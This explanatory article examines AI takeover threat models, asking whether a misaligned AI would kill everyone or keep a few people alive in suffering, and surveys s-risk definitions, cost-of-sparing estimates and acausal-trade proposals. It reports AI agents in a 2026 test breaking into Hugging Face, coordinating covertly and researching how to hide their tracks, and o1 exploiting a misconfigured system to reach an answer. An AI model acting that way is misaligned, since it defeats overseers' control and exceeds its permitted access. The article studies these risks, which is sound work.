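# Could a misaligned AI keep a few people alive to suffer, and would that be worse than extinction?

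## What is a suffering risk, and how does it differ from extinction?

A very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system might take control of the world, kill almost everyone, and keep a small number of people alive, perhaps only one. It might hold them in a building, or scan their minds and run the copies on a computer. Their lives might be comfortable, or so bad that death would be better. Most writing on the dangers of AI deals with a simpler outcome in which everybody dies. Scenarios with a few survivors appear mainly in essays, talks and forum posts. There are no data on such an event, only arguments and some rough personal estimates of its probability.

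### Misalignment, takeover and existential risk

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The term implies no malice, and developers have already seen small cases of misalignment. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the agents had turned an internal software registry into an unauthorised message board and coordinated with one another. CNA's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* adds that they did "extensive research" on how to cover their tracks. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant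 loss of control’*, called the actions "unintended" and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

Misalignment therefore already happens. But the episode is weak evidence about anything larger, because the agents were working towards a test score and controlled only some computers.

The fear for humanity as a whole is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. This goes well beyond the "loss of control" that a United Nations scientific panel described in September 2026. Hindustan Times summarises that term as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People can lose control of one system for an afternoon and then switch it off, which nobody could do after a takeover.

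Extinction means the death of every human being. An existential risk is a risk either of extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes four kinds of existential risk in relation to "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching it, survive but never reach it (which he calls permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

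An AI takeover that leaves a handful of survivors is still an existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that helps explain why. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to the first war is the greater loss. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years or so and the remaining one per cent could still have a long history ahead of them. People whom an AI keeps alive after a takeover have no such history ahead, so the future Parfit cared about is lost even though they survive. There is no settled definition of this loss. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) weighs definitions based on lost potential against others based on lost expected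 value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed).

### What makes a risk a suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of bad things happening on an enormous scale, whereas extinction, according to Bostrom, matters mainly because it prevents good things from happening. Brian Tomasik more or less coined the term in 2013. Later writers cite David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's definition from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The Center is a research group that works mainly on preventing such outcomes.

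Suffering risk, or s-risk, has two definitions. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk by Max Daniel at an effective altruism conference, used the older one: an s-risk would bring severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than all the suffering that Earth has seen so far. Oddly, this fixed threshold could make an otherwise happy galaxy count as an s-risk, because with enough people, even rare accidents would add up to more severe suffering than in Earth's whole history.

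The current text by Althaus and Gloor, from August 2019, defines an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. They count only the suffering that people can do something about. Expected future suffering is the amount of such suffering in each possible future, multiplied by that future's probability and added together. Nobody can calculate this sum, so the definition works as a rough test of whether an outcome accounts for a large or negligible share of expected future suffering.

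Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not a severe existential risk. In it, the future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy beings outnumber the people alive today by about a million billion to one. But there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so humanity has still realised nearly all of its potential. Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that something is lost in a weak sense, because the future would be better still if the 10^25 were happy too.

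The beings in such examples are seldom human survivors. Althaus and Gloor worry about an AI, indifferent to suffering, that builds worker programs or simulates whole ancestral Earths for research, creating minds that can suffer. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into "incidental" ones, where suffering is a side effect of some large project, "agential" ones, where somebody inflicts it on purpose, and "natural" ones, which arise without anyone's intervention. A human captive's suffering could be incidental, if the AI needs something from people and doesn't care how they fare, or agential, if their suffering serves one of the AI's goals. But the s-risk literature gives such captives little attention, and arguments about trillions of digital minds do not automatically apply to them.

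### Scope and severity

Bostrom judges how serious a risk is by its scope (how many people are at risk), its severity (how badly each of them would be affected) and its probability. Scope runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational to pan-generational, which means affecting almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means causing death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are those that are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

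Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contains an earlier, smaller version of the grid. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the order of importance that this grid seems to impose. It objects that global mass suffering falls into a lesser category as long as humanity survives it, and that genocide is by definition not an existential risk. Bostrom partly answers this objection in a note to the 2013 version, which says that one could extend scope to "cosmic" and severity to "hellish", because on some theories of value there are states much worse than death. He does not explore these extra squares.

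In his talk, Daniel places suffering risks (s-risks) at the extreme of both scope and severity, where an event threatens all sentient life in the universe and fills lives with things that anyone would want to avoid. To show that an outcome can be worse than death, he compares a fatal car crash with being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape, which he thinks is arguably worse. He also mentions chickens in battery cages, whose lives, he says, people commonly think are so bad that it would be better not to bring the birds into existence.

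The title of the talk calls s-risks "the worst existential risks", but Daniel notes that some people would not count every s-risk as an existential risk. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, they would say that humanity had reached its full potential. People who hold a suffering-focused ethics, which puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, are unlikely to agree.

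Daniel opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror* that bears on the case of a lone survivor. Greta is an upload, a person's mind scanned and run on a computer. An operator called Matt wants her to run the owner's smart home, and she refuses. He speeds up time for her, so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt does this to make her comply, not because he wants her to suffer. Daniel concludes that severe suffering needs no cruel motive, but he says Greta's ordeal is not an s-risk. It would become part of one if it were multiplied by many orders of magnitude, for instance across a very large population of uploads.

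An AI takeover with one tormented survivor therefore occupies two places on the grid, neither of them in the corner that Daniel reserves for s-risks. The killing of everyone else is pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens to the survivor. The survivor's fate is personal in scope and hellish in severity, like that of Daniel's torture victim.

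A risk's place on the grid doesn't show how likely it is. With no precedent to judge from, Daniel argued that s-risks in general are not much less likely than extinction through AI, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction.

### With and without extinction

Extinction depends on whether any humans are left, and an s-risk on how much suffering there is, in humans or in anything else. Either can therefore occur without the other. The discussion forum LessWrong keeps a wiki, and its entry, LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, gives an example of each combination:

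| | Humans go extinct | Humans do not go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering risk** | A misaligned AI kills all humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | A misaligned AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No suffering risk** | A misaligned AI kills all humans | A misaligned AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without causing immense suffering |

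None of the sufferers in the first example is human, so human extinction would not by itself end the risk of suffering. The "pets" example is an existential catastrophe in which nobody has to be miserable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI as an existential risk, alongside extinction.

Both the LessWrong entry and Grey and Segerie describe s-risks as a kind of existential risk. If Althaus and Gloor are right about their case of 10^25 unhappy beings, the two categories only overlap, because some s-risks would leave humanity's potential mostly intact, though many would also destroy it.

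A few people in torment do not fit the table well. They are alive, so they belong somewhere in the right-hand column, but their lives are far worse than those of the pets, and there are far too few of them to fill a universe.

### Survivors, captives and lives worse than death

Some people could survive an AI takeover in very different situations. They might survive by accident. For example, a group in a remote shelter could live on for a while because the AI had not found them or had no reason to go after them. Their fate would then depend on what the AI did to the planet. The AI might instead keep people alive on purpose in tolerable conditions, like the pets in LessWrong's example, which have food and shelter but no say over anything important. Or it might purposely keep people in lives worse than death, meaning lives so bad that dying would be better for them.

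A preservation outcome is an AI takeover after which the AI deliberately keeps some people alive, whatever their lives are like. This includes the pets and the tormented captives, but not the group in the shelter. Evidence that an AI would keep some people alive doesn't show that their lives would be worse than death. That requires a separate argument about how the AI would treat them. Calling a life "worse than death" also rests on a moral judgement, since Bostrom grants only that some theories of value allow for such states.

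Writers differ on whether a few people in such lives would amount to an s-risk. Daniel's verdict on Greta suggests that they would not, and DiGiovanni writes of "large numbers of future beings". Forum users apply the term more loosely. A February 2025 post filed under the LessWrong entry asks for the probability of "s-risks to contemporary humans", a tiny population by the standards of the original definition. The same entry also gives the term "hyperexistential risk" for fates worse than death, but this too requires an astronomical scale. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, lists "personal disasters" separately from astronomical suffering and extinction, and that category could include a terrible fate that befalls one individual. Under the relative standard of Althaus and Gloor, the answer depends on how much other suffering one expects the future to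 contain and how long the AI keeps its captives alive.

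## Why would a misaligned AI kill everyone, and what would it cost to spare some?

An AI could wipe out humanity without hating anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares says he thinks a superintelligence that was completely indifferent to people and to every other creature that can feel would kill everyone in the course of doing something else. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction through AI.

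Soares assumes that a misaligned AI has already taken over and that it has goals it can pursue better with more matter and energy. Whether such an AI could take over is a separate question. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Soares wrote with his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists it among the points the two have not settled.

### From indifference to extinction

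The first source of energy is life. Soares says, from memory, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. An AI could use this energy to design its technology faster or launch spacecraft sooner. Starting earlier would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant ones out of reach.

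Soares argues that an AI could take energy from both the Sun and the living world, even though the living world holds very little by comparison. In his view, the AI only needs to get more energy out of the biosphere than it uses to extract it. A commenter under the post doubts that a net gain is reason enough, since a young AI has a limited number of machines and might put them to better use taking Mercury apart.

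The Sun would be worth more to an AI than Earth. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of collectors that captures all of a star's light, and Earth would then freeze. Some readers of Soares's post doubted that the solar system has enough material for this. Another reader replied that the inner planets, even without Earth, could cover the Sun's surface with a layer a metre thick, and that Earth would go dark if an AI blocked only the small part of the Sun's light that reaches it.

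The argument does not depend on the Dyson sphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disputes much of the post, thinks it far more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate first.

In the last step of his argument, Soares says that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to monitor people who are trying to evade monitoring. This is the weakest step in the argument. An AI could confiscate the computer chips, as one commenter suggested, or wreck human industry and leave people with Stone Age tools, as another did (although most of them would then starve). A third argued that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the people they guarded. Rivals would threaten the AI most early on, while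 its control is still incomplete.

### Survivors in remote places

Some people might survive the takeover itself. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, one participant wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction through AI was that killing nearly everyone would be very difficult. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places. A nuclear or biological attack might miss them, and the AI might not bother to hunt them because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild.

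AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts most of this but argues that these people would die later, from side effects. Blast radius limits the damage from a nuclear war and immunity limits a pandemic, but an industry that keeps doubling stops only when it runs short of matter and energy. Twenty doublings would make it about a million times larger. Long before it reached the limits of the solar system, it might cover the land with factories and data centres, heat the surface with their waste heat, or cool the planet to near absolute zero for efficient computing, and being hard to find would not protect people from any of these.

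Yudkowsky and Soares tell such a story in their book, about an invented AI called Sable. In The Spectator's summary, solar cells darken the sky and crops fail, fusion generators copy themselves every hour, the oceans boil, and anyone still alive dies. The story illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that growth would be that fast. A commenter on Soares's post expected slower progress. They would have been modestly surprised to see an AI dim the Sun by a fifth within two decades, but found it plausible within a century. At that speed, some accidental survivors could die of old age, but their descendants would face the same industrial expansion and would survive only if the AI chose to hold back.

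### The price of holding back

Christiano objected that Soares had given no numbers for how much an AI would lose by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's growth by about a month, or by hours or days if a superintelligence developed as fast as MIRI expects.

Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that keeping people physically alive would delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources that AIs will eventually reach. Most of that loss comes from the delay, because AIs would set out for other galaxies later. But galaxies drift out of reach over billions of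 years, so a month makes very little difference. Greenblatt adds that after a few decades of expansion, an AI could give humans an entire star and lose very little.

These are two people's guesses about an economy nobody has seen, and Greenblatt calls his notes "low-effort". Even if the guesses are off by a factor of a thousand, sparing some people would still take only a small part of the AI's resources.

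The price also depends on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt distinguishes three options, here with the most expensive first:

| What the AI preserves | How people would live | Greenblatt's guess at the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | On the surface, much as now | Probably under a year of delay, and less than a billionth of resources |
| Living people, but not their environment | In shelters that the AI builds | Probably under a month of delay |
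| Uploads | As software, running or paused | About a trillionth of resources, perhaps less |

To preserve Earth, the AI would have to do much of its early building elsewhere, for instance on the Moon and Mercury. If it sheltered people instead, it could build on Earth at full speed until it could make the shelters, pause to move people in, and then continue, even if that meant boiling the oceans. Uploaded people would need no air or food, but the difference between sheltering and uploading may be smaller than the table suggests. Greenblatt said in the discussion under his notes that rounding people up for scanning would take about as long as rounding them up for shelter.

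Keeping uploads paused would take even fewer resources. A commenter observed that an AI could store them until it met someone who wanted them, and that a person whose upload never runs again is effectively dead. Greenblatt agreed, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run the uploads would do so, because running them takes so few resources.

Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures suggest a reason an AI might keep only a few people, though neither of them argues that it would. An intact Earth would provide for everyone at once, but shelters and scans take resources for each person, and an AI could collect a thousand people from one town much sooner than eight billion from all over the world. If it had only a slight reason to keep humans, it could act on that reason with the fewest resources by keeping a small number of them, or copies of them, in surroundings it designed.

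However, an AI would save very little by keeping only a few people alive instead of everyone. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts. So all of humanity needs about 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI with the resources to keep a thousand people alive could almost certainly keep everyone alive. Saving resources is therefore a better explanation for keeping people in artificial conditions than for keeping only a handful. To keep only a handful, the AI would probably need a motive that a handful of people can satisfy.

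Artificial conditions could turn out badly even if the AI meant no harm. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI unwilling to spare much matter for humans. It digitises everyone's brain, puts the copies into a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first people to master the simulation rule it as dictators until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an example, not a prediction.

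### Yudkowsky's reply: a low price is no reason to pay

Yudkowsky wrote his essay on sunlight against a claim that he hears from "effective accelerationists", people who want AI developed as fast as possible. They say that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. He starts by working out what it would cost an AI to leave a hole in its Dyson sphere, so that Earth still got its sunlight. The share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth equals the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

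πr² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here r is Earth's radius (6,400 kilometres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million kilometres). Because of the hole, the AI would lose a little under half a billionth of the sunlight it could otherwise collect, which is within the range of the other estimates.

Yudkowsky draws an analogy with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give that to a stranger, but a stranger who asks for it won't get it. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", but then the purchase depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on how rich he is. Random generosity would not help the stranger either, because Arnault would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion things, and there are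 far more things than that to spend it on.

Christiano had used similar arithmetic to support the opposite expectation. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. The two comparisons are compatible, because Arnault has no interest in the stranger, while the people in Christiano's examples care at least slightly about what they pay for. The disagreement is about whether AIs would care slightly about humans, which Christiano thinks is quite possible and Soares and Yudkowsky think is unlikely.

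Yudkowsky argues that people can't count on being able to buy the sunlight from a superintelligence. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Ricardo's law assumes that both parties go on existing, and it doesn't guarantee that people can make anything out of Earth's sunlight that a superintelligence would value more than the sunlight itself. Similarly, horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work did not always cover the cost of their hay.

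The essay assumes that at least one AI would want all the light it could get. Yudkowsky's evidence is a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a piece of software that had failed to start because of a fault. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system and used it to start a new copy of the software that revealed the answer. He argues that companies train their models to be persistent because persistent models solve harder problems, and that a company whose AI settled for one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another AI. The swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 fits this pattern. But persistence at an assigned task is weak evidence that an AI would want all of a star's light.

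The economist Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), suggests developing outer space faster so that humans and AIs compete less for Earth's resources. Space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people. If AIs did most of their building there, they would give up less by leaving Earth alone, but by Yudkowsky's argument they would still need some reason to do so.

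Sparing people may take only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources, but this helps them only if the AI weighs what it gives up as a share of its total. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a billionth of everything an AI could reach may still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might still prefer the extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he has a different kind of caring in mind, in which an agent sets aside a small share of its resources for something however much it has. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not care in this way.

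### When a tiny cost decides the matter

Even an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might not act on it, for instance because it is impatient. Greenblatt's low estimate assumes an AI that values a galaxy in the distant future as much as one today. An AI that discounted the future by ten per cent a year would lose about 0.8 per cent of everything it hoped to gain from a month's delay. That is roughly eight million times a billionth, so a slight wish would no longer be enough. Greenblatt adds that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since much of what they stood to gain would have lost its value to them by the time they got it, and that they would be more willing to make deals with people.

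The other reason an AI might kill everyone is that it is racing a rival. Suppose two rival AIs each have an industry that doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, its industry ends up half the size of the other's. AIs as a group lose almost nothing from the pause, but the one that paused could lose the war. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Rivals might also agree to divide everything between them and pause together, in which case sparing people would again require little sacrifice.

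A weaker AI that was still fighting humans would face a similar choice. Christiano thinks it might kill a great many people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to be sure that they were harmless. Some AIs might also never get round to sparing people. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these cost little, though he thinks AIs might do better during a huge industrial expansion.

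Both sides accept the core of Soares's argument. Greenblatt thinks it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but he agrees that all humans would die if the AIs did not care about them and nobody else gave the AIs a reason to keep them. A critic in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's essay, agrees with this too. Soares says that he is arguing only about a wholly indifferent AI, and he finds it plausible that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, because it would then gain something from people. An AI would need a reason to preserve anyone, either in its own goals or in some use it has for the people it keeps.

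## Could people be kept because they are useful to the AI?

An AI might keep people alive for what philosophers call an instrumental reason, which means that they help it get something else it wants. It could do this without caring how they feel. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), an open letter to any misaligned AI that may one day read it, lists many such reasons. Turchin suggests that the AI could use people to reconstruct its own history, put them to work, or trade information about them with aliens. He wrote the letter to persuade, and at one point he tells the AI that he may be a messenger from the owners of a simulation it lives in. The letter is therefore a better guide to which reasons are conceivable than to how strong they are. Turchin gives such messages about a one per cent chance of making a dangerous AI safer.

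How bad each use would be depends on how many people the AI would need, for how long, and in what condition.

### People as objects of study

An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet other civilisations, some of which may consist of AIs built by a biological species. Humanity would be its only example of a species that builds AI. Turchin argues that any advanced AI will want to simulate the human past, both to estimate how likely its own appearance was and to model the alien AIs it might meet. Such simulations would also help it with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of aliens in such a large universe. If it killed everyone early on, it might lose information it could not recover.

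People have made the same argument on internet forums for years. In its strongest form, it applies even to an AI that only wants as many gold atoms as possible. Such an AI would still have to defend its gold against hostile aliens, so it would want to know what aliens are like. One proponent expects humans to remain useful evidence about aliens for billions of years, though he doesn't claim that every superintelligence would keep them for this purpose.

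A darker version is called the "human experimentation" s-risk. The argument is that keeping people or copies of them alive would take few resources, and an AI might find experiments on them slightly more valuable than whatever else it could do with those resources. Even without being cruel, an AI that wanted to know how people respond to pain, fear or isolation would have no reason of its own to leave those experiments out. The subjects' lives could easily be worse than death.

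The number of people kept would depend on what the AI wanted to find out. It could study pain or memory in a few individuals, but it would need a whole society to study how a society comes to build AI. People might suffer just as much in the second kind of research, because a faithful reconstruction of history would have to include the famines, plagues and early deaths that shaped it. DiGiovanni mentions detailed simulations of evolution as a possible cause of incidental s-risks for a similar reason. Such simulations would involve a great many minds whose suffering did not interest the researcher.

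A strong objection to all this is that experiments stop yielding new information. An AI might learn nearly everything it wanted to know from one generation of human subjects, and each further experiment would teach it less, especially about anything it could act on. To be worth keeping, people would also have to be more informative than anything else the AI could study with the same resources, such as other animals, new organisms it designed to test a particular hypothesis, or other AIs, which may be far more varied than humans.

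Diminishing returns limit the share of its resources that an AI would spend on human subjects, but even a tiny share could support research on more people than have ever lived. Turchin estimates that for an AI that controls a galaxy, a millionth of its resources would equal the energy of about 100,000 stars.

Once an AI could scan brains, it would probably experiment on copies of people and have little use for the survivors of the takeover. It could run the same experiment on the same copied person a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which is impossible with a living body. The copies could suffer if software can suffer at all, which DiGiovanni notes is a controversial view in philosophy. An AI might also learn to predict what people would do without running their minds in any detail, as an engineer can calculate when a bridge will fall without breaking one, and then perhaps nobody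 would suffer. So an AI would have the most reason to experiment on living captives just after a takeover, before it has good scans. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

### People as goods for sale

Soares can't rule out that an AI would sell people's brain states to aliens. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also mentions other possibilities, such as an alien zoo or a spare asteroid that the AI turns into a computer for people to live in. He says he hasn't thought much about which is most likely, because he considers all of them minor compared with losing everything else humanity could have done.

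An AI that sold people to aliens would gain whatever the buyers offered, such as matter or territory. But it isn't obvious why aliens would want humans if the AI did not. A commenter who raised this question suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, and a few might care about humans even if the average one doesn't. Turchin adds another possible buyer, a benevolent AI that would take people in.

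An AI that kept people to sell to another civilisation could have to wait tens of millions of years for a buyer. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest civilisation spreading through space probably started at least 100 million light-years away, because a closer one would have colonised Earth already. An AI that kept living people would have to breed them for millions of generations, so storing scans would be much simpler. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humans, while a small living group would need a space base of up to several thousand tons.

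A seller who stored people as scans could easily keep everybody. Buyers who felt sorry for humanity would presumably pay more for all eight billion people than for a handful, but buyers who only wanted specimens might be content with a few. In either case, the stored people would experience nothing until somebody ran the scans.

The buyer would then decide what happened to the people. In a discussion of Matolcsi's essay, Soares distinguishes aliens who would pay out of kindness from aliens with other purposes, who might leave people "twisted according to how they prefer creatures to be". An AI that wanted only payment would have no reason to prefer one kind of buyer to the other.

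Even if the AI could benefit from selling people, it might not need to keep any alive to do so. Turchin suggests that it could preserve human DNA and historical records for billions of years and bring humans back if it ever needed them. That might satisfy a buyer who wanted humans in general rather than the particular people who lived through the takeover.

Turchin also argues more generally that killing humanity is irreversible, while sparing it leaves every option open, so a young AI that isn't sure whether people will be useful should wait. This is a sensible reason for an AI not to destroy information, but here too the AI can keep the information without keeping anyone conscious. Turchin recognises this and asks any AI that must kill people to do so in a "reversible way", by freezing their brains or at least scanning them.

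### Payment from another world

Matolcsi mainly discusses a stranger possibility, that the AI could be rewarded by people it will never meet. This would be a form of acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose that two civilisations are too far apart to exchange messages, and each wants something that the other can do. If each can predict the other well enough, each may do its part because it expects that the other will do the same, and would not have done so for a partner who cheated.

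Rolf Nelson proposed a version for AI in 2007. As Turchin tells it, Nelson promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the hostile AIs that people might have built instead, and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real hostile AI that knew of this promise could not be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones, so it might spare humanity.

Matolcsi replaces the punishment with a reward. He imagines that humanity learns to build AI that pursues the goals its developers intend, and settles a large part of the universe. It then spends a small share of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build AI. Whenever a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the humans outside watch what it does. They give it ten real planets if it leaves its humans free on Earth for at least a billion years and binds itself to doing so before it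 is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. An AI that harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, gets at best a server to run on.

Now suppose that a misaligned AI takes over the actual Earth. It has read about this proposal and can't tell whether it is in a simulation. To take the standard example, let it want as many paperclips as possible, and let *q* be its probability that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability *q* and gives up one planet with probability 1 − *q*. Sparing Earth is the better bet if

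10*q* > 1 − *q*,

which holds whenever *q* is greater than one eleventh, or about nine per cent.

The AI could lose far more than one planet by delaying its expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach. In that case the humans would have to offer more than ten planets, but Matolcsi thinks they could do so, since three galaxies are only a tiny fraction of what they would own.

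*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* also includes terms for an AI that leaves only a few survivors. Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed during its takeover, but he would still give it two if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also give it two for keeping uploads in a virtual world, if they were conscious in the same way as the people they came from. So an AI that had killed almost everyone in a war would still have a reason to look after the survivors well, because the people offering the planets would insist on it.

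Soares disagrees with much of this. First, he thinks the simulations add nothing to the argument. An AI that wants paperclips cares how many exist in total, not where it is probably located, so the number of simulations makes no difference to it. Its decision depends on how much the successful humans can offer, and how large a part of reality they make up compared with the worlds in which humanity failed.

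Soares puts this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in its own branch of reality. If humanity's success had required 75 coin flips to all come up heads, humanity would succeed in only one of every 2⁷⁵ branches, or about one in 40 billion trillion. Even if the humans in the successful branches offered all their matter in trade, they would struggle to get a single star for the humans in the other branches. Soares also expects competing offers from others who would want the AI to use its last planets for something other than humans.

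Matolcsi thinks odds of one in 2⁷⁵ are far too low. If the outcome were so nearly fixed, he says, Soares could do more good by buying bed nets against malaria than by working on AI safety. He also thinks the rescuers need not be close copies of present-day humanity, because any civilisation that had been unsure of its own survival might make the same offer. Soares doubts that this helps enough, because civilisations less like ours would have many more doomed populations to care about and little to spare for ours.

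Other commenters objected to the promise itself. Wei Dai doubted that people alive today can commit their descendants to anything, and compared them to a child who vows to spend all his future money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, and far more of them, in which young AIs that ignored humans came to no harm. Matolcsi thinks that an AI that wants every planet it can get would not be willing to devote as many resources to these simulations as humans would to theirs.

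While working out the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that a successful civilisation would not have to guess which doomed species to simulate. It could watch its own territory for a real species about to launch a misaligned AI, and offer that AI the deal. An AI on Earth can't rule out that it has such neighbours. Soares now thinks a misaligned AI should be willing to take the deal if the neighbours' simulations were convincing enough. But human survival would then depend on the charity of powerful aliens, and nobody knows whether any exist.

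Acausal trade is the most hopeful of the instrumental reasons for keeping people alive, because the deal Matolcsi proposes requires the AI to treat them well. But the mechanism would work equally well for a simulator that wanted them treated differently. Matolcsi acknowledges that his plan could fail if there are too many potential simulators with too many different goals, although he thinks successful humans are the most obvious candidates. The plan could also harm simulated people, since some of the simulated AIs would attack them. Matolcsi would prefer to fill these worlds with actors or with figures that have no inner life. If the AI would notice the difference, he would give the simulated people a good enough afterlife to make them glad they had existed.

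### Workers and caretakers

The most ordinary use for people is labour. Turchin observes that human bodies repair themselves, reproduce, and do complicated thinking on very little energy. An AI might have people sort rubbish or work in factories, or it might use their brains as computers. Human labour would be most useful to an AI that took over before it had enough robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories. It might then need millions of workers, and it would feed and house them well enough to keep them working. But forced labourers have often been treated brutally when their overseers could easily replace them.

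Soares argues that the arrangement would not last. People keep cows, he says, partly because they can't yet turn the same material into something they would like better, and the number of cows may collapse once laboratories can grow good meat. Similarly, an AI would stop dealing with people as soon as it could rearrange their atoms into a better partner, or into a drone that doesn't need to be paid. Turchin quotes a Reddit user who said the worst case they could realistically imagine was an AI farming people for brain tissue, but thought that breeding whole humans for this would probably become unnecessary rather quickly.

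Turchin thinks the AI might leave workers alive after it no longer needed them, because killing them could take more effort than their atoms were worth. He compares them to garbage that nobody bothers to collect. But once the AI stopped maintaining their surroundings, the growth of its industry would probably kill them.

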